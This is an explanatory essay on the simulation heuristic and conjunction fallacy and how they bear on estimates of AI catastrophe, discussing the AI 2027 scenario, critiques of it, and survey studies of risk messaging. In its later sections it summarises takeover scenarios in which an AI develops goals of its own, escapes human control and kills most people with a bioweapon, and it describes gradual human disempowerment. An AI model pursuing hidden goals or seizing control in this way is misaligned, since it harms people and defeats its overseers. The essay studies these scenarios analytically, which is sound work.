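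Something other than felt ease must therefore explain much of the effect. People who search for many examples may also think of more counterexamples, or ease may make them more confident in the examples they find. The effect may also reflect experimental demand, since some researchers asked participants how easy the task was just before asking for the judgment. Felt ease could matter more or less when people imagine the future, because constructing a scenario also produces an explanation of how its outcome could happen.

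### Adding a cause to an outcome

In a study reported in their 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, Tversky and Kahneman asked people in 1982 to estimate the probability of events happening in 1983. Some people saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome with a possible cause. Both groups chose from nine probabilities, ranging from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The table shows the geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

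| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The people who estimated the chance of a flood were among 245 students at the University of British Columbia. The 115 people who were asked about diplomatic relations were attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul, and most were professional analysts. Their average estimate was more than three times as high when the question included an invasion, even though relations could also break down without one.

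Each person saw only one version of a question, so these results don't show that any individual gave inconsistent answers. Some students who estimated the chance of a flood may have overlooked earthquakes. Other problems in the paper do show individuals making the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether Mr F., a man chosen at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The second option cannot be more probable, since it describes only some of the men in the first, but 58% chose it.

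In another version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., and only 29% of 90 students made the error. The two versions contain the same facts, so extra detail cannot explain the difference. The difference arises because Mr F.'s age seems to help explain his heart attack, while Mr G.'s age has nothing to do with it.

Adding a motive to a scenario can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might find. The share who ranked his having killed an employee as more likely than his being a drug addict was 23% when no motive was given, and 50% when the description added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. They observed that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and is not obvious beforehand.

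It would be easy to cite these results as evidence for the simulation heuristic, but Tversky and Kahneman credited other processes. They attributed conjunction errors in general to availability and to representativeness, which means judging probability by how well something matches a mental model, such as a stereotype. For scenarios with a hypothetical cause, they proposed a form of anchoring. The probability of a cause A and an outcome B both happening is

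P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a major earthquake, and a 40% chance that such an earthquake would cause a deadly flood. The chance of both is 2%. But people find it more natural to think about how likely a flood would be after an earthquake, and Tversky and Kahneman suggested that this higher probability raises their estimate of the chance of both. People might arrive at the 40% by mental simulation, but the experiments did not measure how easily participants imagined the events.

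### Scenario exercises with political experts

Companies often use scenarios to make planners less confident in a single forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The economist Bryan Caplan summarizes them on Econlib (2006). Tetlock had the experts imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

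Only one of the outcomes could happen, so the experts overestimated the probability of at least some of them. If an expert's probabilities add up to 158%, an outcome they put at 40% falls to about 25% when the total is scaled down to 100%. The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen.

The experts most affected were foxes (Tetlock's term for people who draw on many ideas) forecasting in their own field. Foxes were generally better forecasters than hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory, but hedgehogs tended to dismiss unusual scenarios, which protected them in this case. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, first published in 2001, Tetlock and Lebow (2017) found a similar resistance in judgments about history. Experts who were strongly committed to a theory and liked definite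 explanations were more likely to reject the idea that events they had already explained had nearly turned out differently.

Tetlock's experts both divided up the possibilities and imagined them in detail, and either could have pushed the total to 158%. When people divide an event into the separate ways it could happen, their probabilities for the parts often add up to more than they would give the whole. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect, and a plain list of possibilities can be enough to produce it.

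*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports unpacking effects among intelligence analysts, including those who used a structured technique for comparing hypotheses. The technique did not make their judgments more accurate. But adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then combining them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%.

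## Vivid and hard-to-imagine AI catastrophes

The simulation heuristic could distort people's estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. A vivid story might make such a catastrophe seem more likely than it is. Someone who cannot imagine how it would happen might conclude too quickly that it won't.

The best-known vivid story is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, to produce it. In the story, AI takes over the research of a fictional American company in 2027, and within about a year it far surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AI has goals of its own. In one ending, the company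 keeps racing a Chinese rival, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and builds AI that does what people want.

### The dispute over AI 2027

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that *AI 2027* persuades through storytelling rather than forecasting. He wrote that people love vivid scenarios but are not good at judging probabilities from them. He compared *AI 2027* to Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, in which people commit the conjunction fallacy by judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), an arts and humanities scholar similarly argued that the stories in earlier books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

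Marcus tried to show how improbable the story is. Suppose it needs eight things to happen, each has a 5% chance, and all are independent. The chance of all eight is

0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 26 billion. He thought that 5% was generous and concluded that the chance of the story coming true was indistinguishable from zero.

Marcus assumed for simplicity that the eight steps were independent, but in much of the story AI systems help build better ones, so each advance makes the next more likely. If the first step has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is 0.05 × 0.7⁷, or about 0.4%. The story is still very unlikely, but about 100 million times likelier than Marcus calculated.

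Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his advice to estimate each stage as if all the previous ones had already happened. Yudkowsky's example was Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. He suspected that Silver had simulated the later stages starting from Trump's position at the time, instead of imagining that Trump had already won the earlier ones.

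Marcus also wrote that if a step doesn't arrive on time, the whole timeline moves back. He therefore estimated the chance that everything happens on schedule, which is much lower than the chance that it happens eventually. An AI catastrophe could also come about in other ways, so the probability of a catastrophe must be at least as high as the probability of this particular story, and could be far higher.

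His other criticisms don't depend on the multiplication. He pointed out that the story often doesn't explain how its AI systems achieve their breakthroughs, and sometimes describes what the president has heard about a system instead of how it works. He also noted that only one of the three forecasts in the scenario's appendix gave superhuman coding a 50% chance of arriving by 2027.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander asked whether the team really thought events would move as fast as they do in the scenario, and answered, "Sort of no". He suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that the team gave events about a 20% chance of moving at least that fast. But the scenario's opening summary called it "our best guess", so a reader could easily have thought that the team expected it to come true.

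Part of the confusion about *AI 2027* comes from how it was written. According to MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary by Max Harms, the story was built by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. Harms warned that this leads to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take because one imagines it going smoothly. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* illustrates the problem by supposing a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. None is likely enough to belong in the story, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one happens. A commenter on the original LessWrong post of *Thoughts on AI 2027* explained that a smooth story can still be the most likely one. For example, it might have a 20% chance, with the other 80% divided among obstacles that each have a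 10% chance.

Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team had tried to avoid making the story too normal, and probably should have included more strange events. They also had to choose specific details they thought unlikely. For example, he recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the AI's particular goals. So the team agrees with Marcus that the story as a whole is improbable, but finds its general course much more plausible than he does.

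They defend the detail mainly because it gives critics something definite to disagree with. Critics did object that the story has one company well ahead of its rivals, and one of the scenario's authors agreed in the comments on the LessWrong post that the race now looked closer than they had thought.

Writing a story can also reveal problems to its authors. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a later scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. While writing it, the team realized that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They then added a crash programme to develop it. A general call for an international agreement could have hidden this problem.

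The same article warns that people who write a scenario may come to overestimate its likelihood, and a footnote attributes this to the simulation heuristic. But while the team was writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the story's rapid takeoff moved from 2027 to 2028. Working on a vivid story did not stop him from moving away from its date, though he is only one person and was also following the news about AI at the time.

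### What researchers have measured

Marcus worried that the vividness of *AI 2027* would make readers believe it too readily. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, thought the public would instead dismiss the scenario as unrealistic, because people have a poor intuitive grasp of exponential growth. Neither measured readers' views before and after reading the scenario.

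The closest thing to such a measurement comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

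The increase was largest among people who had heard little about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

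This is what one would expect if the event made catastrophe easier to imagine for people who had never thought about how it might happen, but also if they were hearing good arguments for the first time. Both explanations predict that experts would change less, since they already knew the arguments and could presumably already imagine the scenarios. The survey did not measure how easily people could imagine a catastrophe.

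The study had no control group, and Soares was reporting on the effect of his own talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend and may have felt pressure to give higher estimates afterwards. The size of the changes is imprecise because people chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number. Moving from "40–60%" to "60–80%" counted as a rise of 20 points, even if someone had only gone from 59% to 61%. If the nine people with little familiarity who raised their estimates had each moved up by one such range, their group's average would have risen by exactly 12 points. The "expert" result rests on two of the ten self-described experts.

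Tabi Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia a short story about an AI risk such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed an individual victim, while others described the scale of the harm with statistics. All the stories increased concern about AI, but those about individual victims increased it more. Participants found these stories more vivid, and a statistical analysis indicated that vividness explained the difference in concern.

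However, Ward and colleagues measured concern rather than probability. Reading about a victim may make someone care more about a harm without making them think it more likely. A vivid story may also be no easier to construct than a dull one, since the writer has already connected its events.

The strongest evidence that messages about AI catastrophe change beliefs comes from three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned participants to read either nothing or five news items, each with a headline and a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants then rated various outcomes, including existential risks.

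Participants who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they were rating how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome, so someone could give a high rating because AI is capable of causing human extinction while thinking that it almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi recognized that this wording might mix different judgments, so they added separate questions about an outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact. The main article doesn't report an estimate of how much the news items changed the judged likelihood of existential risks. The items also differed in subject rather than vividness, so participants may have treated them as evidence that AI was dangerous.

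Talk of extinction may also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, while those about jobs and children did best. They suggested that extinction by AI is too abstract and unlike anything people have experienced, but they took this explanation from other psychological research and did not test it. People might instead find extinction easy to imagine but improbable, or think that signing a petition would do nothing to prevent it.

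Trippenbach and colleagues recommended talking about harms that have already happened, such as suicides after conversations with chatbots, because these come to mind easily. The AI incidents of 2026 also let people recall real cases of what they once had to imagine.

### When no path comes to mind

Films such as *The Terminator* have made it easy to picture an AI catastrophe. It is harder to think of a plausible series of events that leads there from today's AI systems, and the simulation heuristic concerns this second task. A person who tries and fails may reason as follows:

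1. I can find no path from the present to an AI catastrophe.
2. If a catastrophe were likely, I would find one.
3. Therefore, a catastrophe is unlikely.

This is an argument from incredulity, which infers that something is false or unlikely because one cannot imagine how it would happen. It is not always a bad argument. A locksmith who can find no way to open a safe has some reason to think that it is secure. How much the failure shows depends on how likely the person was to find a path if there was one to find. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in light of new evidence, makes this precise:

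new odds = old odds × P(no path found, if catastrophe is likely) / P(no path found, if catastrophe is unlikely).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe is likely, and tries to find a path to one. If catastrophe is unlikely, they would fail 90% of the time. If they would fail only 10% of the time when it is likely, then failing should lower their 50% to 10%. But if they would fail 80% of the time even when it is likely, failing should lower it only to 47%.

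There are several reasons to think people would often fail. One is that a catastrophe might have many possible causes. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes disasters that need several conditions together from those that any one of several conditions could cause. If AI catastrophe is the second kind, it could be likely even though no single path to it is convincing.

Counting many paths can also make a catastrophe seem too likely, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* suggests. If twenty independent paths each have a 1% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. If someone overestimates each chance at 5%, the combined chance comes out at about 64%. The paths to AI catastrophe are also probably not independent. Many of them require AI that can overpower humanity and has some reason to do so, and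 if no one ever builds such AI, none of those paths can happen.

People may also overlook a slow catastrophe. Kahneman and Tversky expected gradual change to be harder to imagine than dramatic turning points. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control without any AI staging a takeover. Governments and businesses currently depend on people to work, pay taxes and buy things, which gives people some influence over them. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, that influence could disappear through a long series of decisions that each seem sensible. Someone who imagines AI taking over on a particular day would miss this possibility.

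Finally, people may be unable to foresee what a more capable opponent would do. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with chess in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the subject of the Harvard event. An amateur who plays Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. If they could reliably predict its moves, they could play as well as it does.

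But the amateur has good evidence that Stockfish is stronger, because it has beaten so many players, and knows that it plays to win. The comparison applies to AI only if there are independent reasons to believe that a future system will be able to defeat humanity and have a motive to do so. Lifland, who takes AI takeover very seriously, said on AXRP that he thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, since keeping people alive would take few of its resources. A strong chess program can also lose if it starts without its queen, so an AI's chances would depend on the resources it could get as well as its intelligence.

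Some people dismiss AI catastrophe without trying to imagine how it could happen. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Washington Post* article that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Human extinction will always be hypothetical to anyone able to discuss it, so calling it hypothetical is very little evidence about its probability.

A careful search by specialists is better evidence than one person's failure to imagine a catastrophe. In 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the research organization RAND tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but could not rule it out. This is a reason to doubt that extinction would be easy, even for a capable AI. It is much weaker evidence about AI catastrophe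 in general, because they examined only three methods and did not consider how people could survive but permanently lose control.

People who worry about AI catastrophe sometimes reason from incredulity too. Lifland said the *AI 2027* team tried to write a happy ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than a few months, but had trouble making it realistic, which he thought was worth knowing. AI Futures Project likewise treats it as a "big red flag" if someone proposing an AI policy cannot write a plausible story in which the policy solves the hard problems.

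Inferring that something is unlikely because it is hard to imagine is more reasonable for a policy than for a catastrophe. People have to be able to describe a policy before they can carry it out, but a catastrophe can happen without anyone having described it. Still, a good outcome doesn't have to come from a policy that someone has already thought of, so the team's difficulty in writing a happy ending is only limited evidence that things will end badly.
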